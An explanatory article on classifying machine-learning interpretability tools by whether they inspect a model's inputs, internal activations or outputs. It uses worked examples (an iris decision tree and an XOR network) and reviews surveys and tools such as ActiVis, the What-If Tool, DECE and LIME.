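# Grouping machine-learning interpretability tools by the data they inspect: inputs, internal activations and outputs

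## What goes into a model, what it computes, and what comes out

Machine-learning interpretability is the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs and how to explain this to people. The field has no settled definition. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) define it broadly to include any insight into the data, the learned model or the model's output that a person can understand.

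One way to group interpretability tools is by the data they inspect: a model's inputs, its internal computations, or its outputs. This grouping helps users choose a tool that suits their model and question. It also helps readers understand what evidence supports a finding, since a tool that uses only a model's outputs provides different evidence from one that reads its weights.

A trained model is a function, a rule that turns an input into an output. A programmer chooses the rule's general form but leaves some numbers unset, and a training procedure sets them using examples. After training, anyone who has the rule can follow each step from an input to its output.

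### One flower, followed through a tree

A decision tree makes this easy to see, because it consists of yes-or-no questions. The example in scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure*, a page from the manual of a popular Python library, is a tree that sorts iris flowers into three species. Each input is a row of four measurements. From 112 training flowers the procedure settled on two questions:

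- Is the petal at most 0.8 cm wide? If so, the flower goes to an end point (a "leaf") that holds only *Iris setosa*.
- If not, is the petal at most 4.95 cm long? If so, the flower goes to a leaf that is 91.7% *Iris versicolor*. If not, it goes to a leaf that is 97.4% *Iris virginica*.

If a flower's petal is 2.4 cm wide and 5.1 cm long, it is too wide for the first leaf and too long for the second, so the flower reaches the third leaf and the tree returns *Iris virginica*. The 97.4% is the share of training flowers in that leaf that belonged to this species (38 of 39).

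The row of measurements is the input data. The two split rules and the path this flower took through them are the intermediate data, which is whatever the model holds or computes between input and output. The species label is the output data, and so are the percentages if the user asks for them.

Input data may be table rows, sentences, images or graphs. The term also covers the datasets that these inputs come from, including any labels that people have attached for training. In *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, a survey that tried to sort tools by whether they inspect input, internal or output data, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) note that the direct input to a model may not be the raw recording. In one study of facial expressions, the researchers extracted 14 measurements from videos of faces, such as the vertical movement of the chin, and tracked them over time. These measurements are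 the input data, so a tool that inspects them cannot reveal details of the video that they leave out.

Intermediate data depend mostly on the type of model. A decision tree has split rules. A neural network has weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and activations, which are the numbers its units produce for a particular input. A tool built to display the intermediate data of one type of model will usually have nothing to display for the other.

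The form of a model's output depends on its task rather than on the type of input. Wang and colleagues observe that a classifier returns class labels whether its inputs are photographs or bank records, and a clustering model returns group numbers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the usual forms for language tasks. A model that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable can return one number, the probability that a review is favourable. A model that tags parts of speech returns a probability for each possible tag, and these must sum to one. A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next, and a system can generate text by repeatedly picking one of these words and appending it.

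Networks commonly use a function called softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, softmax turns the two largest of six raw scores, 3.2 and 1.2, into probabilities of 0.74 and 0.10. This last step can change the numbers considerably, so it matters whether a tool takes them before or after softmax.

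### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a network as nested functions, so a network with three layers is f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x))). The last layer is called the output layer, and the layers before it are called hidden layers.

Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the results together, and then adds a number called the bias. It then usually applies a simple non-linear function, and the result is the unit's activation. The most common function may be ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

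Here is a complete network, which will go by the name of network A. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

The weights on the inputs are all 1. The biases of the hidden units are 0 and −1, and the weights into the output are 1 and −2. Suppose both inputs are 1. Then h1 is ReLU(2), which is 2, and h2 is ReLU(1), which is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. If each input can be only 0 (off) or 1 (on), there are four cases in all:

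| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Jurafsky and Martin work through nearly the same network, which they take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. (Theirs applies ReLU to the output as well, which makes no difference to these four cases.)

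The hidden columns show how the network computes its output. For these inputs, h1 is the number that are on, and h2 is above zero only when both are. The output equals h1, except when both inputs are on, when the network subtracts 2 from it. The two middle rows have the same hidden values, 1 and 0, so after the hidden layer the network no longer distinguishes "only the first is on" from "only the second is on".

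XOR is a common example because a single unit cannot compute it, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Suppose the unit returns 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To get the first and last rows of the table right, b and w1 + w2 + b must both be at most zero, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, is at most zero. To get the middle rows right, w1 + b and w2 + b must both be above zero, so their sum, which is also w1 + w2 + 2b, is above zero. This is a contradiction, so no choice of weights works, and the network needs at least one unit between the inputs and the output.

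Network A also shows that intermediate data come in two kinds. The weights and biases are the same in every row of the table, while the activations change with the input. Similarly, the iris tree's split rules are fixed, but the path through them depends on the flower. Explaining why the network gave a particular answer to a particular input requires the activations, but the weights are enough to work out what it would do with any input.

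A person chose the weights in network A, but in practice training sets them, and there are far too many to read off like this. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which no human could follow step by step. This is the main reason people need interpretability tools.

### Visual analytics

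Many of these tools are interactive pictures. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010), a book from a European research project, defines visual analytics as the combination of automated analysis with interactive visualisation, for understanding, reasoning and decision-making with very large and complex datasets. The computer analyses the data and shows what seems important, the analyst zooms in or changes a setting, and the computer analyses the data again. *Visual Analytics* argues that a plain overview no longer works well for massive datasets, because it gives people too little idea of where to look next.

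In machine learning, the data to inspect are a model's. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced TensorFlow Playground, which is about the simplest case. People change the structure and settings of a small network in a web browser and watch how it responds, without writing code. Tools for larger models have to be more selective, and Wang and colleagues give examples for each kind of data.

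For input data, DeepVID can draw each image of a handwritten digit as a dot, with similar images close together. The user draws a loop around the dots between the 4s and the 9s to select the images most likely to confuse a classifier. For intermediate data, ActiVis shows a grid with a row for each group of inputs and a column for each unit of a network. A darker circle in a cell means that the unit responds more strongly to that group. For output data, Ren and colleagues draw one vertical axis per class and a line for each image, which crosses each axis at the height of the predicted probability for that class. Four images to which the model gives about equal probabilities of being a 3 or a 5 then stand out as four lines with the same two peaks.

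Visual analytics is therefore a way of working with data, not another kind of data. The term doesn't specify which part of the model is displayed.

### What an examiner may see, and which models a method fits

Not everyone who examines a model can get at all three kinds of data. A company that built a model has everything, and a customer who pays to use it over the internet may have only the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take their vocabulary for this from software testing. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing more. White-box access is the ability to read, and usually to change, the model's weights, activations and gradients. (A gradient measures how much the output would move if some other number, such as an input or a weight, moved a little.)

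With black-box access to network A, an examiner can fill in the columns for x1, x2 and the output. White-box access adds the two hidden columns and the weights, and lets the examiner experiment by changing the network's internals. If the examiner changes the −2 in the last step to 0, the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2. The output is now the number of inputs that are on, which confirms that h2 cancelled this count when both inputs were on.

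Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, but its definition varies. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a limited view of the inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to the logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions that a business typically holds when it deploys another company's model, but not to the weights. Definitions of white-box access also vary, though all those cited here include the weights. The 2026 paper also includes the training data. Casper and colleagues put training data in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and source code. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access covers source code but typically not the training data.

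Given this much variation, the label alone is a poor guide to what information an examiner had. Casper and colleagues seem right to conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

The term "black box model" is also ambiguous. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses it for either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Only the second meaning concerns access, so an engineer with full white-box access to a large network can still be dealing with a black box in the first sense.

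The other pair of terms describes methods. A model-agnostic method can be applied to any model, and a model-specific method works only for one type or family. Permutation feature importance is a standard model-agnostic method. It shuffles the values of one input feature across a dataset, runs the model again, and measures how much its errors grow. In the table for network A, the x1 column is 0, 0, 1, 1. If we shuffle it to 1, 1, 0, 0 and leave x2 alone, all four answers are wrong, so the network depends on x1. The same method works on the iris tree. Reading off split rules is model-specific because network A has none. Searching for the images that most strongly activate a given unit of a network is also model-specific, because a tree has no such units.

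Access concerns what an examiner may see, while the terms "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" concern which models a method fits. Allen and colleagues define both terms without mentioning access. They call a method model-agnostic if people can apply it to any model and interpret the result in a similar manner each time. The shuffling test is therefore still model-agnostic when the developer running it can see every weight of network A. People often confuse access with model-agnosticism, understandably, because a method that never uses a model's internals has little to tie it to one type of model. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an older edition of the textbook that contains *Methods Overview*, states that model-agnostic methods by definition cannot have access to a model's internals, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists "model agnostic" among the properties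 of black-box audits.

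## Sorting tools into three groups, and why one survey ended with two

There is a good case for sorting tools by whether they inspect inputs, internal activations or outputs. These groups follow the order in which a model runs, so people can place a tool if they know which part of the process it shows. They can also tell from the group what they would need to collect. Inspecting inputs requires a copy of the dataset, and inspecting outputs requires the model's answers. Inspecting activations requires access to the model's internals and extra code that records the activations as the model runs.

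The three groups can also include tools that examine a dataset before any model exists. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes several. Profiler searches tables for anomalies such as missing values and duplicates, sorts them into types, and recommends charts that may reveal their causes. VIVID helps experts find out why values are missing from studies that follow the same people for years, for example because a group skipped follow-up examinations, and then fill the gaps. Both tools clearly inspect inputs, but it makes little sense to classify them as model-agnostic or model-specific, since no model has been trained yet.

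### How the survey chose its papers

Wang and colleagues tried this grouping on visual analytics papers from 2016 to 2022. (Their survey appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024.) They searched three visualisation conferences, IEEE VIS, EuroVis and PacificVis, and three journals that cover the same field. They then narrowed the results in four steps:

1. They read titles and kept 591 papers that seemed to combine visualisation with machine learning.
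2. They read abstracts and introductions, and dropped papers whose titles contained words like "deep" or "learning" for some other reason. This left 555.
3. They read the methods and looked at the figures, and dropped papers that use machine learning to improve visualisation rather than the other way round. This was by far the largest cut, and it left 180.
4. They dropped papers that perform no operations on data, which left 143. Some of these were conceptual frameworks, and others dealt only with a model's architecture or settings.

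Of the 143 papers, 81 are about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The other 62 either are about classic models, such as decision trees, or propose something general enough to apply to any model.

### Why three labels became two

Wang and colleagues began labeling each paper by which of the three kinds of data it focused on. (They cite a 2018 US patent application about building network models for the three kinds.) They soon found that almost all the papers covered both input and output data, so the papers differed only in whether they used intermediate data.

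Three yes-or-no labels allow seven combinations if at least one answer must be yes. If the answers for input and output are nearly always yes, only two combinations are common: all three kinds of data, or input and output without intermediate data. The scheme then separates tools only by whether they use a model's internals. Wang and colleagues equated these two groups with model-specific and model-agnostic methods, and dropped the scheme because earlier surveys had already used that distinction.

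Nearly every paper covered both inputs and outputs, and Network A suggests why. The values of h2 only make sense next to the inputs and the output. People who want to understand a model usually want to know why certain inputs lead to certain outputs, so a tool built for them will show some of each. Visual analytics papers also tend to describe whole systems with several linked views. A system may have separate views of the dataset, the activations and the errors, and a label for the whole paper has to cover all of them.

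Wang and colleagues published no count for the two groups. The 81 papers on deep learning and the 62 others do not correspond to these groups. The 81 include DeepVID, which Wang and colleagues describe as model-agnostic. The 62 include work on tree boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, and a tool for tree boosting is presumably model-specific. To count the groups, someone would have to label all 143 papers again.

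### The same labels on eight tools

Labelling a few tools by what they display, and separately by what they need to display it, makes it easier to see what happened.

*OoDAnalyzer* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a tool for finding out-of-distribution images, which are test images that the training data cover badly. In one experiment, the training images showed dark dogs and light cats, and half of the test images showed light dogs and dark cats. A classifier trained on such data may rely on colour, and can confidently mistake a white dog for a cat. The tool places similar training and test images close together in a grid, so the user may find the white dog surrounded by white cats.

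The tool describes each image in ten ways, six using neural networks and four using older image-processing methods. It trains three simple classifiers on each type of description, thirty in all, and averages the probabilities they give to each class. The image's score is the entropy of this average, −Σ p·log p, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. If fifteen classifiers label the white dog a cat with probability 1 and the other fifteen label it a dog with probability 1, the average is 50–50 and the score reaches its maximum for two classes. On the dogs and cats, 92% of the fifty highest-scoring images were out-of-distribution, compared with 68% for an earlier method that used five copies of one network with different random starting points.

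The tool also shows heatmaps of the image regions that mattered most to a prediction, using a method by Selvaraju and colleagues. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists this method among those that compute gradients. The heatmaps therefore require white-box access to the model, even though the tool is for examining datasets.

*DendroMap* (Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues, 2022) also deals with image datasets. The tool needs a list of numbers for each image, which can be raw pixels or activations from a hidden layer of a neural network. It starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups until one remains. The user then zooms in from the largest groups to the smallest. Bertucci and colleagues used activations in their user study. For one dataset they chose a layer further from the output so that the groups would depend less on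 the classes the network had learned. If the user also supplies a model's predictions, DendroMap marks the errors.

The What-If Tool and Squares focus on a model's outputs. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents a black-box tool. A user can change one value in a row of census data, such as a person's capital gains, and see whether the model now predicts a high income. *Squares* (Ren, Amershi and colleagues) draws each item as a small square whose vertical position shows the predicted probability of a class. Items that the model assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly, appear on one side of the axis, and members of the class that it missed appear on the other.

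DeepVID generates images that change gradually from a 4 into a 9, runs the classifier on them, and trains a surrogate model (a simple copy of the classifier) to show where the answer switches. It uses a second network to arrange the original images on the screen.

The remaining tools look inside neural networks. Kahng (2017) developed *ActiVis* through design sessions with more than 15 researchers and engineers at Facebook. It shows a grid of activations and a map of the network's computations. *LSTMVis* (2016) is for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry hidden activations forward. The user selects a stretch of text, and the tool finds other passages in the dataset with a similar pattern of hidden activations. *ConceptViz* (2025) lets users explore concepts in large language models using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a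 combination of a few learned features. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, present a similar tool that groups thousands of these features into clusters, because people cannot easily browse them one at a time.

| Tool | What it displays | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| OoDAnalyzer | Training and test images, a score for how badly the training data cover each one, heatmaps | Both sets of images, training labels, features from six networks and four older methods, thirty small classifiers, gradients for the heatmaps |
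| DendroMap | A dataset's images in nested groups, with errors marked if the user supplies predictions | A list of numbers per image: hidden activations, compressed codes from another network, or raw pixels |
| What-If Tool | Data points, statistics for each input feature, predictions before and after an edit | A sample dataset and a model that it can run |
| Squares | Items placed by predicted probability, with errors marked | The items, their predicted probabilities and their true labels |
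| DeepVID | Images that resemble two classes, and generated images between them | A classifier that it can run, a second network to arrange the images, and a generator |
| ActiVis | A map of the network, and activations for groups of inputs | The network's structure and activations, and inputs to group |
| LSTMVis | Sequences, hidden activations, and passages with similar patterns | A recurrent network's hidden activations across a dataset |
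| ConceptViz | Concepts in a language model | The model's activations and a sparse autoencoder |

The middle column largely reproduces what Wang and colleagues found. Most of these tools display inputs, and at least five can also display predictions or errors, although several look like clear examples of one group.

The right-hand column is more informative. ActiVis, LSTMVis and ConceptViz need data from inside the model being examined, while the What-If Tool, Squares and DeepVID don't. OoDAnalyzer and DendroMap are harder to place because they mainly display a dataset but usually need activations from some neural network, which may not be the model the user cares about. DendroMap can also produce the same kind of picture from raw pixels, without a network.

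Sorting tools into only two groups also obscures some practical differences. Squares can probably work from a saved table of predictions, whereas the What-If Tool and DeepVID have to run the model on new inputs. An examiner who has last month's records but can't query the model could therefore use Squares but not the other two. Tools in the "uses intermediate data" group also take very different amounts of work to set up. ActiVis requires recorded activations, but ConceptViz also requires training a sparse autoencoder on them or finding one that another team has trained.

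Wang and colleagues removed several tools in their last step, including Net2Vis and DNN Genealogy. Net2Vis extracts the architecture of a convolutional network, a type often used for images, and draws it as a diagram for publication. DNN Genealogy charts how neural network architectures developed over the years. Neither uses data that pass through a model. An architecture exists before training and is not an input, an activation or an output. Net2Vis also fits poorly into the two-group version. It is model-specific because it works for one family of models, but it uses no intermediate data unless we count the architecture itself. It was reasonable to exclude such tools from a survey about data, but Wang and colleagues then equated "uses internals" with "model-specific" in a collection that no longer contained some of the clearest counterexamples.

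### Five data types by six tasks

Wang and colleagues replaced the scheme with one that groups tools by the type of data the model takes in and by what the tool does with data.

For the first question they tried the division between structured and unstructured data that database researchers use, but most of the papers fell on the unstructured side. They then noticed that designers tailor models to the form of the input. Convolutional networks suit grids of pixels, for example, and recurrent networks suit sequences. This led to five types:

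- tabular data, such as census records
- sequences, such as text or weather measurements
- multi-dimensional arrays, which are mostly images
- graphs, such as social networks
- multi-modality data, which combine several types (a video is a sequence of images)

The survey considered sorting tools by intermediate or output data instead, but these vary so much with the model and application that it would have needed many more subcategories.

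For the second question they first grouped papers by type of chart, but learned little about machine learning in particular from doing so. They then took the verbs from the passages where each paper lists its users' requirements and merged the similar ones. This left six tasks: present, explore, compare, assess, generate and improve. "Generate" covers any tool that makes new data, including the What-If Tool when a user edits a row. "Improve" means changing the data to get a better model. ConceptExtract does both. Its users found that a network was bad at detecting objects in shadow, so they added artificial shadows to training images and trained the network further on the results.

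The full table of counts divides the six tasks into fifteen subtasks. These are some of the more telling columns:

| Data type | Present single items | Assess input quality | Assess output performance | Assess bias | Generate data directly | Improve labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 32 | 2 | 26 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Sequence | 45 | 4 | 21 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Array | 47 | 6 | 31 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
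| Graph | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-modality | 12 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A paper can appear in more than one row (the first column adds up to 144, one more than the number of papers). Even so, the entries for assessing a model's output add up to 87, compared with 12 for assessing the quality of its input. This difference didn't show under the first scheme because nearly every paper counted as covering input data. These tools routinely display some inputs, but few check whether the inputs are of good quality.

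The new scheme also loses information, because it doesn't record whether a tool needs a model's internals. Rauber and colleagues plot images by their activations in an early and a late layer of a network to show how the layers gradually separate the classes. Their work shares cells with DeepVID because both present single items from array data and explore the data across several stages or spaces, but DeepVID can work from a network's outputs without access to its activations.

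Wang and colleagues still use the three original kinds of data in places. They give separate examples for input, intermediate and output data when they explain the "present" task, and they split much of the "assess" task between input and output. The labels seem to work well enough for a single view or operation, but they fail when each paper gets one set of labels for everything its system does.

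Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labelling was a matter of judgement. For example, a paper might mainly compare models but include a short case where the comparison slightly improved one, and it is debatable whether that counts as "improve". They published a spreadsheet with their reasons for all 143 papers, so others can check. The choice of venues is probably a bigger limitation, because they left out conferences on human-computer interaction and on language processing. Including those might have changed the numbers.

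### Sorting by stage

Other surveys sort tools by stage, which seems to let them keep three or more groups. Yuan and colleagues sorted 259 papers, mostly from 2010 to 2020, by whether the tool helps before (37 papers), during (78) or after (144) the building of a model. The first group contains tools for improving data and choosing input features, including Profiler and VIVID. The second contains tools that help developers understand, diagnose or steer a model. The third contains tools that present a finished model's output to the people who use it, without showing the model's internal workings.

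These groups resemble input, intermediate and output data, and none of them is empty. But Yuan and colleagues sort tools by purpose, not by the data they need. They put OoDAnalyzer in the group for tools used before model building, although it requires thirty trained classifiers and draws heatmaps from a trained model. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the tool, since three of them helped create it. By purpose it belongs there, because it shows developers which images to add to the training data. Conversely, the middle group includes tools that explain why a model gave a certain output for a certain input, and people can sometimes do that without looking inside the model.

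Lee and colleagues sort nearly 70 works on large language models and safety into four groups. The first traces a model's behaviour to its training. The second traces an output to particular input tokens, which are words or word fragments in the prompt. The third examines the model's internals while it runs, and the fourth prompts the model to explain itself in the text it generates.

The group for input tokens shows the difficulty best, because knowing that a method belongs to it doesn't tell users whether they can run it. Some of its methods read attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that govern how much one token draws on another, and others compute gradients. Both need white-box access. Methods that replace or remove tokens and observe how the output changes, or that ask the model which tokens mattered, need only black-box access. Grouping all of these together is reasonable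 because they all explain an output in terms of the input. The group for training has a different obstacle, since the companies that build these models often keep the training data secret.

Both schemes avoid the collapse, but only because they sort by a different criterion. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) goes further in this direction, with a scheme of six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality, and the channel through which people receive the explanation. Paterakis and colleagues argue that most existing work on explanation covers only the model's output. Their scheme helps identify what nobody has explained yet, but none of its components is reserved for a model's internals.

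Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, come closest to repairing the original idea. They ask which part of a model a picture draws on, and allow seven answers:

- input data
- training configuration
- model structure
- learnable parameters, such as weights
- transient state, such as activations
- dynamics, meaning change over time
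- output results

Wu and colleagues divide intermediate data into weights and activations and give architecture its own category, where Net2Vis would fit. They also label individual figures, up to three per paper, and a figure can have several labels.

They applied this to 128 papers from the IEEE visual analytics and visualisation conferences between 2010 and 2024, with 331 figures. People labelled the figures from 46 papers and a language model labelled the rest. When tested on figures that people had already labelled, the model scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing labels. Output results appeared in 120 papers (93.8%) and input data in 75 (58.6%). The share for outputs fits what Wang and colleagues saw, but the share for input data is well short of "almost all", so input data does divide the papers when they are labelled this way. Part of the gap may come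 from the rule of three figures, because a paper can show its inputs in an unlabelled figure. The two collections of papers also differ. Still, the result suggests that the collapse from three groups to two depended on how Wang and colleagues labelled papers as well as on the tools themselves.

The finer categories also show something a simple yes or no would miss: papers that show activations or model structure were relatively uncommon, but they had more citations per year than their numbers would suggest. Wu and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the number of years since it came out, counting the year of publication, so a 2017 paper with 100 citations scores 10. Work of this kind has also declined in recent years, at least at these conferences.

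The seven categories still don't capture the right-hand column of the table of tools, because they describe what a figure shows of a model, and a tool may need data that its figure doesn't show. DendroMap's picture of a dataset would probably get the label "input data" whether its groups came from raw pixels or from a hidden layer.

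## The case for tools that need only inputs and outputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued that people should often choose tools that ignore a model's internals, even when they have access to them. At the time, the usual way to get explanations was to use only models simple enough for people to read directly, such as short decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this restriction gave up too much, but they weren't arguing against tools that read a neural network's activations.

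Using only models simple enough to understand directly reduces accuracy. To judge whether a sentence is favourable, a model must handle a huge vocabulary and combinations such as "not bad", which no short list of rules could cover. If a separate tool provides the explanation, developers can use whatever model works best.

People also want different explanations. Someone debugging a classifier may want the evidence against a prediction, while someone else wants to know what would have changed it. People also differ in how much detail they can tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. A readable model offers one kind of explanation, and developers usually have to fix its level of detail in advance. A separate tool lets them change the explanation without changing the model.

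A tool that needs only inputs and outputs can also explain a model in different terms from those the model uses. Many models take in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. People can't read these lists, so they can't read even a simple model that uses them, but a separate tool can still give its explanation in words.

Tools that need only inputs and outputs also let a team replace its model and keep the same form of explanation, so users don't have to learn a new one. A team choosing between two models can explain both in the same way, even if one is a list of rules and the other a neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for the sentence "This is not bad", using one classifier that looks at single words and a recurrent network that works from a numerical summary of the whole sentence. Both explanations were bar charts of word weights. For the recurrent network,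 "not" and "bad" both got positive weights, although only their combination made the sentence favourable.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede several difficulties. A flexible model may use the same input feature differently for different inputs, so explanations of single predictions can contradict one another and are hard to combine into an overall picture. Some legal or ethical settings require an exact explanation, which can make a black box unacceptable or even illegal. Explanations of black boxes are also harder to act on. Users can correct some readable models directly, but for black boxes Ribeiro and colleagues had only tested removing bad input features and retraining.

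They also accept that a readable model may be preferable when it is just as accurate, which can happen with a small number of carefully designed input features. Accuracy is then no longer a reason to choose a less readable model. The remaining argument is that tools needing only inputs and outputs make it easier to switch and compare models, which matters less to someone who has one model and intends to keep it.

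### Changing one input and watching the output

The simplest method is to edit an input and run the model again, which the What-If Tool lets users do. When Wexler and colleagues raised one person's capital gains in census data from $3,411 to $20,000, a neural network's score for a high income rose from 0.336 to 0.991.

The tool can also find the most similar person in the dataset who got the other prediction. It measures similarity by adding up the differences between two people across all input features. It divides each numerical difference by that feature's standard deviation, so that differences in dollars don't outweigh differences in years. In this case, the most similar person with a predicted high income was slightly younger, worked longer hours, and had capital gains of $0.

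This seems to contradict the first result, in which raising the gains raised the score. In a third view, the tool runs the model at ten evenly spaced values of one feature, keeps the rest of the row fixed, and plots the scores. The plot showed that the network had learned that large gains indicate a high income and small gains a lower one, while zero, the value for 90% of people, did not clearly indicate either. A user who had stopped after one edit would probably have concluded that more gains always mean a higher score.

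A researcher at a large technology company used the same kind of plot on a model that was already in service. For one feature, the line was flat for every data point the researcher checked, although the feature should have mattered a great deal. A bug in the surrounding code was keeping the feature from reaching the model. Someone who read only the model's weights might have missed this bug, which is a good argument for testing from outside.

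The What-If Tool can also plot an average over many data points, but a flat line is weaker evidence in that case. In network A, the small network that computes "exclusive or", the output averages 0.5 both when x1 is off (outputs 0 and 1) and when it is on (outputs 1 and 0). The average line is therefore flat, even though changing x1 changes the output in every case.

### Searching for a counterfactual

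A counterfactual example is an altered input that changes the model's output. A rejected loan applicant might learn that an income of $40,000 instead of $30,000 would have been enough. When both of network A's inputs are on, switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

The What-If Tool looks for counterfactuals among real data points. Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), in *DECE*, present a visual tool that generates new ones. It starts with several candidates and adjusts them to make this quantity as small as possible:

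L = L_valid + λ1·L_dist + λ2·L_div

L_valid measures how far the candidates are from getting the desired prediction and is zero once they all get it. L_dist is the total distance between the candidates and the original input. L_div becomes more negative as the candidates move apart, which rewards a varied set of options. The numbers λ1 and λ2 set how much closeness and variety count.

The tool then keeps only the few features that changed most in each candidate and repeats the search with the others fixed, because people find advice with few changes easier to use. Finally, it adjusts unrealistic values, for example by making a number of pregnancies a whole number. Users can also lock a feature or limit its range. For example, a student who asks how to get into a graduate programme can lock the rating of the university they attended.

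Counterfactuals can show that a model treats two groups differently even when its predictions for them are nearly the same. In one of Cheng and colleagues' scenarios, a developer checks a credit model by comparing men and women who have good jobs and healthy savings and want to buy a car. The model predicts good credit for all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women, so it seems to treat them almost equally. The developer then searches for counterfactuals, which here are loan sizes that would change the prediction. Those found for the men are all above 10,000 Deutschmarks, but some of those found for the women are below 6,000. The men can therefore request much larger loans than some of the women before the model predicts bad credit.

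Cheng and colleagues call their approach model-agnostic, but their prototype searches for counterfactuals by following gradients, so it needs more than black-box access and doesn't work on decision trees. Gradients make the search efficient, but the idea of a counterfactual doesn't require them, and the What-If Tool searches without them.

### LIME: a simple model near one prediction

Ribeiro's group had a particular tool in mind when they made the case for model-agnostic methods. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, approximates a complex model with a simple one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single input. The explanation is the solution to this problem:

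ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

- x is the input whose prediction we want to explain.
- f is the complex model, and f(x) is usually the probability it gives to a class.
- G is a family of simple models, such as straight-line formulas, and g is one member of it.
- π_x(z) is a weight that is larger when another input, z, is closer to x.
- L measures how badly g imitates f near x.
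- Ω(g) measures how complicated g is.
- ξ(x) is the resulting explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues mostly use linear formulas and set L = Σ π_x(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))². Here z′ represents z as a list of 1s and 0s that record which parts of the original are still present. The weight π_x(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. They make Ω infinite for any formula that uses more than K parts, which rules such formulas out.

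To explain why a classifier considers a review favourable, LIME would do the following:

1. Make thousands of copies of the review, each with some words removed at random.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
4. Pick at most K words, and fit a straight-line formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of those words.

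The weights in the formula are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. With 5,000 samples, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees, and around ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. Nearly all of that time is spent running the model on the samples.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so that they knew which features LIME should find. It found more than 90% of them on average. These models were fairly easy cases, since one type was linear until its final conversion to a probability.

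A more telling example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects, which lack such headers. A second classifier, trained after people had removed many of the misleading words, did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the first classifier, but most people without training in machine learning picked the second when they saw the explanations.

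Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but there was no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations.

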